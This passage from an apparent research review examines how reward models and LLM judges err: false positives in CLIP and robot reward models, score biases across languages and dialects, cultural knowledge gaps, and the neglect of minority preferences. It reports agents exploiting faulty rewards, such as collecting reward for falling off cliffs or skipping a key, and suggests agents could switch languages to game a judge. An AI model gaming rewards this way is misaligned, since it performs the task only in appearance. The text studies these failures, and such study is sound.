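Agents trained with CLIP rewards alone did worse than agents given no extra reward, although the difference was tiny in Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid, adding CLIP rewards to the novelty bonus also removed much of the bonus's benefit. The Crafter results are harder to interpret because a fixed list of instructions is poorly suited to events such as zombie attacks.

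On recorded Crafter games, about 98% of the attempts that these CLIP models accepted were real successes. But a learning agent gets into situations that the recordings don't cover, and it returns to the ones that earn reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

To separate the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with simulated rewards computed directly from the game state. They gave agents these rewards, along with a novelty bonus, in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

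| Simulated reward | Agents that reached the exit (%) | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.55 |
| Correct | 100 | 0.61 |
| Also pays a little for getting near each target | 73.3 | 0.18 |
| Pays for the steps in any order | 16.7 | 0.05 |

The reward in the first row effectively has only false negatives, and agents trained on it still always found the exit. False positives did far more damage. In the last row, agents skipped the key and kept walking to the locked door, which earned them the reward for the final step. In a separate test, removing some of the correct rewards also did less harm than adding small false ones.

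An agent that misses a reward can keep exploring, but a false reward encourages it to stay where it is. False negatives are harmless only if something else guides the agent. With neither the novelty bonus nor a simulated reward, no agent reached the exit, whereas all of them did with the correct simulated reward alone. If a pretrained model is the only source of reward and rejects every letter opener, the agent won't learn to fetch one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their very difficult tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

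Their remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once per instruction, sets a strict threshold, and gives smaller rewards for instructions that trigger them very often. It raised the Minigrid score of the first CLIP reward from 12.4 to 37.5, but lowered the Crafter score from 9.4 to 8.0, because survival in Crafter requires repeating steps such as drinking. The threshold comes from recordings of successes, which someone would have to collect for a rare goal.

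### Settling for a more common neighbour

False positives are a bigger problem when successes are rare. Suppose a reward model rewards 90% of successes and 5% of failures, whatever the goal. If the agent succeeds in half its attempts to fetch a mug, 95% of the rewards go to real successes. If it succeeds in 1% of its attempts to fetch a letter opener, only 15% of the rewards go to real successes.

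If these errors are random, success still earns 18 times as much reward as failure on average, and the agent should eventually learn the task. Errors that favour one particular failure are worse. Suppose a table knife lies next to the letter opener, and the agent picks up the knife in 80% of its attempts but the letter opener in only 20%. The reward model counts picking up the letter opener as success 90% of the time, and picking up the knife 40% of the time. Trying for the knife then earns an average reward of 0.32, compared with 0.18 for the letter opener.

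Training therefore makes the agent go for the knife more often. With practice it could perhaps pick up the letter opener in 80% of attempts and earn an average reward of 0.72, but it practises this less and less. The problem can get worse if many other users ask for knives, because the agent is then already good at fetching knives when someone asks for a letter opener.

No experiment has yet shown this with goals of measured rarity, but reward models do make the mistake it depends on. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to put an onion into a big pot but instead put an egg on the pot and left the onion on the table. The two reward models of Lee and colleagues, RoboReward 4B and 8B, gave this 4 and 5 out of 5. The example was chosen to showcase a rival model, which gave it a 1. It also shows that the mistake doesn't require rarity, since onions and eggs are both common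 on the web.

### Errors on different robots

Lee and colleagues gave 22 models 2,831 recorded episodes to grade, covering 14 types of robot and 23 data sources. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, at 0.67 grades, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. A small version of Qwen2.5-VL had the highest, at 1.61. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues had used it to filter their generated examples before people checked the test set.

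No model was accurate on every set of tasks. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks, but 1.39 on tasks where a two-armed robot handled towels. On a set of household tasks such as making coffee, its error was 1.20, compared with 0.10 for Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked 12th overall.

Lee and colleagues list how many episodes from each source they used for fine-tuning, but nobody sorted the sources by how rare their goals are. RoboReward 8B did better than the Qwen3-VL model it started from on 19 sources, the same on one and worse on three. Those three are among the six sources with fewer than 400 training episodes.

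This is weak evidence that fine-tuning can also favour what is common in its data. The three test sets have only 60 to 95 episodes each, one of the increases was just 0.05, and the source with the fewest training episodes, 97, showed the largest improvement. The episode counts also measure robot recordings, not how often a goal appears on the web.

For other newer models on this benchmark, Leng and colleagues report average errors of 0.68 (Kimi K3), 0.78 (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 0.88 (Claude Opus 5). The figures depend a good deal on the test procedure. *D&A* (2026), which has a model describe the video before grading it, reports 0.63 for GPT-6 Astra, while Leng and colleagues report 0.55. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports 1.11 for RoboReward 8B, far above the 0.67 originally reported. *Robometer* (2026) argues that large models do well on this benchmark partly because they only have to choose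 one of five grades for the final state.

### Whether better grades produce better agents

Before building the benchmark, Lee and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on recordings predicts how well an agent learns from it. They saved a reward model at several stages of its training and used each version to train robot policies on three simulated tasks. More accurate versions tended to produce more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

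This need not contradict the experiment of Razin and colleagues, in which the perfectly accurate reward did badly, because the two studies measure accuracy differently. A model that gave every failure a 3 and every success a 3.1 would have perfect pairwise accuracy, but its grades would be far from the human ones. The average error that Lee and colleagues use penalises such a small gap, so it is probably the better guide to learning speed.

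They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a yellow towel and opening a drawer. The reward came from a person, from RoboReward 8B, or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model whose average error on the benchmark was 0.91. The table shows the success rate (%) over 20 trials.

| Reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 10 |
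| Person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

RoboReward 8B produced 88% of the improvement that human rewards did on the drawer task, but only 64% on the monkey task. Gemini produced 44% and 7%. So the same reward model can work much better for one goal than another, even with the same robot and learning algorithm. Two tasks can't establish whether this is because toy monkeys are less common than drawers. The monkey task also involves more steps, and it was harder for the robot even with human rewards.

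Gemini overrated failures and underrated a success. It gave 5 out of 5 when the drawer had stayed closed and 2 when the robot had opened it. It also gave a 5 when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video in which the drawer stayed closed, it wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box along. They suspect that it guessed the usual course of events from partial evidence. Such guesses would probably be less reliable for unusual goals, where the usual course of events is a poor guide.

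But a reward can be useful without being very accurate. Wu and colleagues' model scores progress on a scale from 0 to 1. It picked the labelled tenth of that scale only 14% of the time, and its average error was 0.30. Policies trained with its scores still improved on all four of their real-robot tasks.

### Adding failures to the training data

Most public robot recordings show successes, so a reward model trained on them has few examples of what to reject. Lee and colleagues created failures without filming any by keeping the video of a success and changing the instruction. If the video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the instruction "clean the pot on the stove" earns a 1, while an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf earns partial credit. They also cut videos short so that the robot only partly fulfilled the original instruction.

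These additions reduced the average error of RoboReward 4B from 1.45 to 0.85. Without the shortened videos, the error was 1.08, so both methods helped. On RoboArena, a source with many real failures, the error was about 0.80 with or without the additions, so a developer who tested only there would not have seen the improvement.

Changing the instruction should help the model tell similar objects apart, because it teaches the model that the same video can be a success for one object and a failure for another. But the new instructions can mention only objects visible in the video. If no robot recording contains a letter opener, the method can't teach the model what one looks like. GPT-5 mini also described the videos and checked the results, while people checked only the test set. If GPT-5 mini mistook a letter opener for a knife, the mistake could end up in the training data.

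### What an average hides

Suppose an agent learns 100 goals. It succeeds 90% of the time on each of 95 common goals and 20% of the time on each of five rare ones. Its average success rate is

$$\frac{95\times 90+5\times 20}{100}=86.5\%,$$

only 3.5 points below what it would be if the rare goals worked as well as the common ones. If the average is weighted by how often people ask for each goal, and the rare ones account for 1% of requests, it rises to 89.3%. The people who make those requests still get what they want only one time in five.

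Averages can also lead a developer to choose the wrong reward model. Suppose another model produces an agent that succeeds 87% of the time on the common goals and 70% on the rare ones. Its average is 86.15%, so it looks slightly worse, even though its agent's success rate is only 3 points lower on the common goals and is 50 points higher on the rare ones.

Real evaluations show the same effect on a small scale. In *Robo2Process* (2026), additional training lowered RoboReward 8B's average error across data sources but raised its error on RoboArena from 0.996 to 1.018.

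Lee and colleagues give each source equal weight, so RoboArena, with 1,000 of the 2,831 episodes, doesn't dominate the result. If an evaluator did the same with common and rare goals, the first agent would score 55% and the second 78.5%. The evaluator would first have to know which goals are rare.

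## Scores across languages and dialects

Rarity is fairly easy to measure for languages because Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training datasets, publishes the share of its pages in each language. Translators can also change the language of an answer while keeping its content, which comes close to varying rarity alone. Reward models often give higher scores in languages with less web text, the opposite of what one might expect from the recognition studies.

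### The same answers in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested eight evaluators on prompts and responses in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Four were LLM judges, which gave grades from 1 to 5, and four were preference-trained reward models. The prompts and responses came from RewardBench, where each prompt has a better and a worse response. Zhou and colleagues compared languages using only the worse responses, because scores for the better ones cluster near the top of the scale.

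The LLM judges gave the same responses an average grade of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. On a common scale measured in standard deviations, the reward models' average scores ranged from −0.54 for English to 0.54 for Greek. Across the 23 languages, those with a smaller share of Common Crawl tended to get higher reward-model scores (rank correlation −0.81). The pattern was weaker for the LLM judges. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, also graded languages with less web text more generously, with correlations between −0.58 and −0.73.

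The study classifies all 23 languages as high- or middle-resource, and it puts even Hindi in the high group. None is low-resource in the usual sense of having little text in the training data, so the correlation provides little evidence about Yoruba or Wolof.

Zhou and colleagues also used each model's median score as a cut-off for every language. The share of responses above the cut-off differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. These were all the worse responses, so many of those above the cut-off probably shouldn't have passed. On safety prompts, a reward model from Skywork scored 23% of the English responses above the cut-off, but 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a prompt asking why free speech leads to hate speech, the response that went along with the premise scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

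The same model still ranked the better response to that prompt above the worse one in both languages. Its pairwise accuracy on safety prompts was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a developer who checked only this measure would have noticed at most a small difference.

Pairwise accuracy was more mixed in the full results than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they describe it as uniformly high. The four reward models averaged between 83% and 91% on chat and safety prompts, and one ranked only 56% of the Hebrew chat pairs correctly. Some models are therefore also worse at ranking in some languages. But acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even where accuracy was above 95%, so poor ranking can't fully explain the differences.

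### When a constant bonus matters

Suppose that a language adds the same amount to every score. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ in language $\ell$, the score is then

$$s(x,y,\ell)=q(x,y)+b(\ell),$$

where $q$ is the score that the content would get if language made no difference and $b(\ell)$ is the language's bonus. For two responses $A$ and $B$ in the same language,

$$s(x,A,\ell)-s(x,B,\ell)=q(x,A)-q(x,B).$$

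The bonus cancels, so its size doesn't affect pairwise accuracy. For the same reason, fitting the model to human comparisons won't remove the bonus if annotators only compare responses written in the same language.

The bonus is also harmless in training if the prompt fixes the language of the response and the agent receives the raw score. Its contribution to the expected slope that the training algorithm follows is

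$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b(\ell)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=b(\ell)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=0,$$

because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. GRPO removes the bonus exactly, since it subtracts the average score of the responses to each prompt. The reward variance doesn't change either.

A shared threshold is different. If a response earns a reward only when $s>T$, its content has to satisfy

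$$q(x,y)>T-b(\ell),$$

so a language with a large bonus has a lower bar. Suppose $q$ follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 0, and two languages have bonuses of 0.5 and −0.5. The reward model then accepts 69% of responses in the first language and 31% in the second. This gap of 38 points is similar to the larger ones that Zhou and colleagues found, although pairwise accuracy in the example is identical.

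An agent trained with such a threshold would be rewarded in Greek for answers that get no reward in English, so it would have a weaker incentive to improve its Greek. The same could happen to a robot that takes spoken instructions, if the VLM that grades it scores the same behavior higher when the instruction is in Greek. The evidence so far comes from text, though, and a VLM's score also depends on the video.

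The bonus matters too when the agent can choose its language. A Greek answer $A$ beats an English answer $B$ whenever

$$q(x,B)-q(x,A)<b(\text{Greek})-b(\text{English}).$$

With the average reward-model scores above, the right-hand side is 1.08 standard deviations, so the Greek answer could be considerably worse and still score higher. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents may learn to switch languages for this reason, but they didn't train any agents. In their tests, the prompt and the response were always in the same language. A Greek reply to an English question may lose more for being in the wrong language than it gains from the bonus.

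*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compares answers in different languages side by side. When the question was not in English, some judges almost always preferred the English answer, while others almost always preferred the answer in the language of the question. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model, was among those that preferred English. Yet when it graded answers separately in the study by Zhou and colleagues, its average grade was 4.32 in Hindi and 3.84 in English. The grades a judge gives to separate answers therefore do not reliably predict which language it will prefer in a direct comparison.

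### Correcting the average

If the problem were only a constant bonus, a developer could subtract it. Zhou and colleagues computed the average score $\mu_\ell$ in each language and the overall average $\mu$, and replaced every score with

$$s'(x,y,\ell)=s(x,y,\ell)-(\mu_\ell-\mu).$$

This is equivalent to using a separate threshold for each language. When it was tested with four reward models on four groups of prompts, the average difference between the highest and lowest acceptance rates fell from 33.4 points to 11.6. The average reduction over the 16 tests was 60.9%.

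Some of the remaining difference comes from the spread of the scores, which was widest in English and narrowest in Persian. Two languages with the same average score can still have different shares of responses above a threshold. In addition, 18.8% of the variance in the corrected scores came from individual responses that did unusually well or badly in a particular language, which adjusting each language's scores by a single number cannot correct.

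The correction also requires the same content in every language. If a developer applied it to an agent's ordinary output, and the agent's Greek answers were worse than its English ones, subtracting the averages would hide the difference. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by using translations. But they estimated the averages on the same responses they used to test the correction, so the correction might work less well on new responses.

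### Does uncertainty explain the higher scores?

One might expect a model to give lower scores to text it understands less well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the opposite happens because a model has a stricter standard for good writing in a language it knows well. They measured its uncertainty about a response as

$$\text{NLL}=-\sum_t\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) and $P$ is the probability that the underlying language model gives it after the preceding text. The more the text surprises the model, the larger the sum. When they averaged over all reward models and prompts, languages with a larger sum also had higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

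This evidence is weaker than it looks. In separate tests of each model on each group of prompts, the correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from −0.66 to 0.86. The sum also grows with the number of tokens, and models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens. For one of the Llama-based models, the sum was 2.6 times as large in Hebrew as in English, but the average per token was about 34 in both. So the sum mostly reflects how finely the model splits the text. An average of 34 is also strange, because guessing at random among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give only about 12, so there may be an error in how the probabilities were computed.

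Other measures of uncertainty don't have this problem. For two of the LLM judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five written verdicts on each response and measured how much the verdicts differed in meaning. Languages with more varied verdicts tended to get higher grades, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. Across individual responses, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.24.

In 15 of 16 tests, language still helped to predict the score after controlling for summed surprise. Within a single language, more surprising responses did not reliably score higher. On difficult chat prompts, one reward model scored them higher in all 23 languages, and another scored them lower in all 23. These results partly reflect length, since longer responses have larger summed surprise. Uncertainty may well contribute to the bonus, but it doesn't seem to be the only cause.

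### Common words within a language

An earlier study, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), found that reward models favour common words. Ten open reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to the question about the greatest thing ever and to two variants of it. The study then compared the scores with how often the words occur in written and spoken English.

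More frequent words scored significantly higher in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever, in eight when it asked for the greatest and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more frequent in English, which could explain the results for "best" and "greatest". When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". So the evidence that common words score higher is fairly strong for "worst" but much weaker for "best".

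There are exceptions. The smallest Gemma-based model gave a score of 4.28 to "love" and 4.22 to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues because they concern different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compare the same content in different languages, while Christian and colleagues compare different words within a mostly English vocabulary. Both effects can be present at once:

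$$s=q+b(\ell)+c\,\log f_\ell,$$

where $f_\ell$ is how common the wording is within its language and $c$ is positive. Suppose two words are equally good answers, a common English word scores 1.0 and a rare one 0.4. If Greek adds 0.8, the corresponding Greek words score 1.8 and 1.2. The common word wins by 0.6 in either language, even though the language with less web text has the higher average.

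Christian and colleagues used only English word frequencies, so they didn't test whether $c$ is positive in Greek. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from other languages in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*. They gave GPT-4o pairs of texts in 30 languages, one written by a person and the other a version machine-translated into another language and back. They showed each pair in both orders and kept only the consistent verdicts, to rule out a preference for the first or second text.

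GPT-4o chose the machine-translated version much more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, sometimes even when the translation had changed the meaning. The versions it preferred tended to be more predictable for a language model, and their internal representations were closer to those of English text. An agent trained on such judgments in Yoruba might therefore learn to write Yoruba that sounds like a translation from English. Zhang and colleagues reduced the bias by fine-tuning a judge to separate these two features from the information it uses to judge.

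Frequency doesn't explain every low score for a word. Among replies to the question about the greatest thing ever, Christian and colleagues found "homosexuals" near the bottom of one model's ranking and "blacks" near the bottom of another's. They also compared the models' rankings with one from a website where 12,515 people had ranked thousands of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. "Black people" was around 200th in the human ranking but averaged 6,591st across the models.

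The website's users are not a representative sample, and asking for the single greatest thing is an odd test. But "Black people" is a common phrase. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected as harmful, and that the models therefore learned to give the names themselves low scores. If so, more text about these groups would help only if it included enough good responses that mention them.

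### African American Language

A dialect can be unfamiliar to a model without being a separate language. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They translated the prompts and both responses in 1,843 RewardBench examples, excluding programming questions, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. They then ran the models on the original and translated versions.

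Pairwise accuracy was lower on the translated examples for all 17 models. The drops averaged 4 percentage points and ranged from 1 to 7, and 12 were statistically significant. For the original prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly ranked a refusal above a response that gave a PIN. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model ranked the response that gave a PIN higher.

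A constant penalty for the dialect couldn't have caused this, because it would cancel when both responses are in the dialect. The models must therefore be worse at telling good dialect responses from bad ones, and adding the same number of points to every dialect response wouldn't fix that. Mire and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the preference datasets contain little African American Language.

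All 17 models also gave lower scores to the translated responses than to the originals. The rules may partly explain this, since speakers had rated the naturalness of the respelled text at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs of real texts, mostly tweets with human translations into mainstream English, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. But these texts were not responses to prompts, and the models scored them with an empty prompt. It is therefore uncertain whether reward models generally penalise the dialect as people actually write it.

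In a further test, the prompt was in African American Language and the response was in either that dialect or mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream response higher. An agent trained on such a reward would learn to answer in mainstream English. Some users may want this, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect. But the reward would also push the agent toward mainstream English for users who want answers in African American Language.

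It is unclear why Hindi gets a bonus while translated African American Language gets a penalty. The models may treat Hindi as a different language but the dialect as English with mistakes. None of these studies tests this explanation.

### How much depends on the judge

So far, the direction of the bias has depended on what is unfamiliar, but it also depends on which model does the scoring. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five LLM judges reach the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. They used 25 languages and five tasks, including question answering, mathematics and summarisation. All the answers were reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one.

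They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e},$$

where $\bar P$ is how often the verdicts in two languages agree and $\bar P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Fu and Liu put the average at about 0.3, but their detailed results average only 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement with the English verdicts tended to be highest for European languages and was particularly poor for low-resource ones. For Llama 3.3 on mathematics, agreement between Telugu and English was practically zero.

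Low values of kappa can be misleading here, though. On question answering, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, the chance agreement $\bar P_e$ is already 95.4%, so a kappa of 0.14 means that verdicts in two languages agree about 96% of the time. The few rejections, however, fall on different answers in different languages. The problem is more serious in mathematics, where GPT-3.5 rejected a quarter of the correct answers.

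Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved agreement. A majority vote of three open models was nearly always more consistent than the worst of the three, but for yes-or-no verdicts it beat the best one on only two of the five tasks. A developer who knows which judge is best may therefore gain little from the vote.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) is the most direct test of how the choice of judge affects grades. The researchers collected over a million grades from four open models in 27 languages. Eighteen of these are low-resource African languages, so the study covers the languages that Zhou and colleagues left out. Most of the graded texts were human-written reference answers. The researchers also varied the instructions in nine ways, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning or writing the instructions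 in the language of the answer.

The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in grades, the type of instruction for 1.2%, and particular combinations of the two for another 5.6%. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions from English into the language of the answer, Gemma 3 graded 0.83 points higher on average and Aya Expanse 0.32 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5. For Yoruba, Gemma graded 0.76 points higher and Aya 2.16 points lower. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions for only some of the languages, so bad translations may have caused part of these changes. But both judges received the same translations, so bad wording alone can't explain why their grades moved in opposite directions.

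Higher grades aren't necessarily more accurate. On a set of African-language translations with human ratings, Gemma's grades correlated with the ratings at 0.46 when the instructions were in the target language, while Aya's correlated at 0.22. Among the main types of instruction, this was Gemma's best result and Aya's worst, so translating the instructions seems to have made Gemma's grades more accurate and Aya's less so.

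The instructions can also change which languages a judge scores higher. Averaged over the four judges, low-resource languages scored 0.13 higher than English when the instructions were in English, but 0.21 lower when the judges reasoned step by step. These averages cover different texts in each language, so they are less reliable than comparisons of translations, but they suggest that the higher scores Zhou and colleagues found for languages with less web text may not extend to languages with very little.

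Many studies would miss such effects because they rely on one judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that, of 650 research papers that mention LLM judges, only 33 use them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings. Those 33 commonly rely on a single judge.

Unfamiliarity can therefore raise or lower a score, and a developer can't correct for it without measuring the particular model. Deducting points from every language with little web text would make sense for the Skywork model, which gave generous scores in Ukrainian, but with Aya and Yoruba instructions it would lower grades that are probably too low already.

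## Cultural knowledge and minority preferences in reward models

A reward model that scores every language evenly could still serve some groups badly. It may lack information about what a group wants, or it may have that information and still give a higher score to what most people want. For example, the vegetarian in the ocarina workshop asks the robot for a lunch without meat or fish. One reward model may accept a soup because it fails to detect fish in the stock. Another may detect the fish and still score the soup highly because most of its annotators liked such soups.

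Examples of soups with fish stock would help only the model that misses the fish. More comparisons from the same annotators would not help the model that detects it, because they would just measure the majority's preference more precisely.

### Testing cultural knowledge

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models for missing cultural knowledge with a benchmark called CARB. Its 8,576 prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety, and language use such as idioms. They are in ten languages, each representing one culture or a few related ones. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the one appropriate response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. Language models wrote the appropriate responses from reference text about the right culture and the others from mismatched text.

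The table shows the accuracy (%) of four of the ten best models. The first two are LLM judges, and the other two are preference-trained reward models.

| Model | German | Thai | English | Arabic | All ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.4 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.1 | 73.6 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
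| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.3 | 68.6 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

Qwen3-235B had the highest average score. The highest score in any language was 85.3%, for German, while no model scored above 70.4% for Arabic.

Zhang and colleagues report that, across the 50 best models, accuracy tended to be higher in languages with more training data. The top ten don't fit this pattern well, because the seven LLM judges among them all did better in Thai than in English. The other three, which were preference-trained models, did better in English. The prompts also differ between languages, so some sets may be harder. For instance, in the English questions about language use, the wrong responses were often almost as good as the right one.

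Safety was the easiest area, with most scores around 80%, and values were the hardest. The values questions come from the World Values Survey, so the right answer presumably reflects what most people in a country said. A model could therefore score perfectly and still fail to reflect the views of minorities within that country.

Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement about the culture itself. When three people checked a sample, they agreed only 72% of the time on whether the supposedly right responses were appropriate. (The main text of the paper puts agreement at over 80%, but the detailed results reach that level only for the wrong responses.)

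To test what affects the scores, the researchers edited 100 responses each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. In one version they replaced the cultural concept that the answer depends on, which should change the score a lot. In the others they made superficial edits by removing the name of the culture, translating the response or rewording it. Replacing the concept changed the scores most for three of the ten models tested, but the superficial edits changed them more for the seven weaker models.

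A reward model isn't necessarily wrong to score an answer differently after translation, since someone who asks in Arabic may not want an answer in another language. But a reward model that relies on the name of a culture could teach an agent to write "in Saudi culture" before a wrong answer.

CARB accuracy also predicts how well trained models answer questions about culture. Zhang and colleagues trained one language model with 17 reward models. The reward models' CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variance in the trained models' performance on cultural questions, while their accuracy on a translated version of the general test RewardBench explained less than 10%. A reward model can do well on general questions in many languages and still be unreliable on local customs.

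Fine-tuning seems to supply much of the missing cultural knowledge. Training the small model Qwen2.5-7B to write down cultural criteria before its verdict raised its accuracy in three languages from 62.6% to 78.8%. But an existing method retrained on the same data reached 75.5%, so the data probably mattered more than the criteria. *CRISP* (2026) extends this research to scenarios that imply a cultural norm without stating it.

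### When 80% want something else

Now suppose that the reward model has all the knowledge it needs. For some prompt, 80% of the annotators always choose response A and 20% always choose B. If $d=r(A)-r(B)$ is the difference between the scores, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula means minimising

$$L(d)=-0.8\ln\sigma(d)-0.2\ln\sigma(-d),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} .$$

The minimum is at $\sigma(d)=0.8$, which gives

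$$d=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39 .$$

A million more comparisons from the same population would give the same result. A policy that maximises this reward gives everyone A, including the people who wanted B.

In practice, training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,e^{d/\beta}=\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\,4^{1/\beta}.$$

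If the starting policy produces A and B equally often, a penalty of $\beta=1$ leads to A in 80% of answers and B in 20%. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of A to B is $4^{10}$, so B appears about once in a million answers.

Copying the population's shares is not a good solution either, because the policy then gives many people the wrong answer at random. The table shows the percentage of the time users get what they want under each option.

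| Policy | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| A for 80% of answers, B for 20% | 80 | 20 | 68 |
| A and B equally often | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A or B depending on who asks | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option. If the 80% who choose A find meat only slightly tastier and the 20% who choose B can't eat it, the annotations still split 80 to 20. If getting B matters more than four times as much to the minority as getting A does to the majority, always giving B has the higher average benefit, but the fitted reward still favours A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes conditions under which the best single policy maximises the average reward over different types of user. Finding that policy may require knowing which annotator made which choice, which datasets often don't record.

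All of this assumes that the prompt doesn't reveal who is asking. If the user writes "I'm a vegetarian", a single reward model can in principle learn to prefer the lunch without meat, because the prompt is part of its input.

### Attention to the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a more general version of the problem. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of a single reward model fitted to everyone, $\phi_u$ the parameters that would fit group $u$ alone, and $\eta(u)$ the group's share of the annotators. Then

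$$\|\phi-\phi_u\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $D$ limits the size of the features from which the model computes its score. From this they derive a minimum loss for the group when a developer trains a policy on the single reward. They call this an impossibility result, because no amount of data removes the loss.

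The bound depends only weakly on the group's size. If the group shrinks from 20% of the annotators to 1%, the minimum mismatch rises by about a quarter. Distinctiveness matters more, since doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the minimum. The actual loss can be much larger than the minimum.

To measure the effect, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes and fitted a single reward model to mixtures of their choices. The table shows its pairwise accuracy in per cent. The last column weights the two groups by size.

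| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 64.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 68.5 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 68.9 |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10:1, the reward model matches the minority's preferences less often than chance. Most of the drop in agreement happens between 1:1 and 2:1, so even a sizable minority can be affected. The weighted average doesn't show this drop because it is about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1.

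Their remedy starts by fitting a separate reward model to each group. If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, an algorithm assigns every annotator to the reward model that best explains that person's choices, refits the models and repeats. In their experiments, all users were in the right group after four rounds. The policy then maximises

$$\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big],$$

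minus the usual penalty. At each step, the program works out which group currently has the lowest reward and updates the policy in that group's favour.

With one pair of groups, the resulting policy beat the model it started from in 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. A policy trained on a single reward from the 10:1 mixture reached 55.1% and 45.1%. However, the separate reward models seem to have come from evenly mixed groups, so the single reward from the 1:1 mixture is a fairer comparison. The policy trained on that reward reached 56.0% and 52.0%, which reduces the advantage of separate rewards for the minority from 15 points to 8, equivalent to only four of the 50 test prompts.

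In another test, 80% of simulated annotators liked positive film reviews and 20% liked short ones. A single reward produced long, positive reviews, while the new method produced short, positive ones. This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both short and positive. When two groups want incompatible things, the same rule leads to the result in the third row of the earlier table, where each group gets what it wants half the time.

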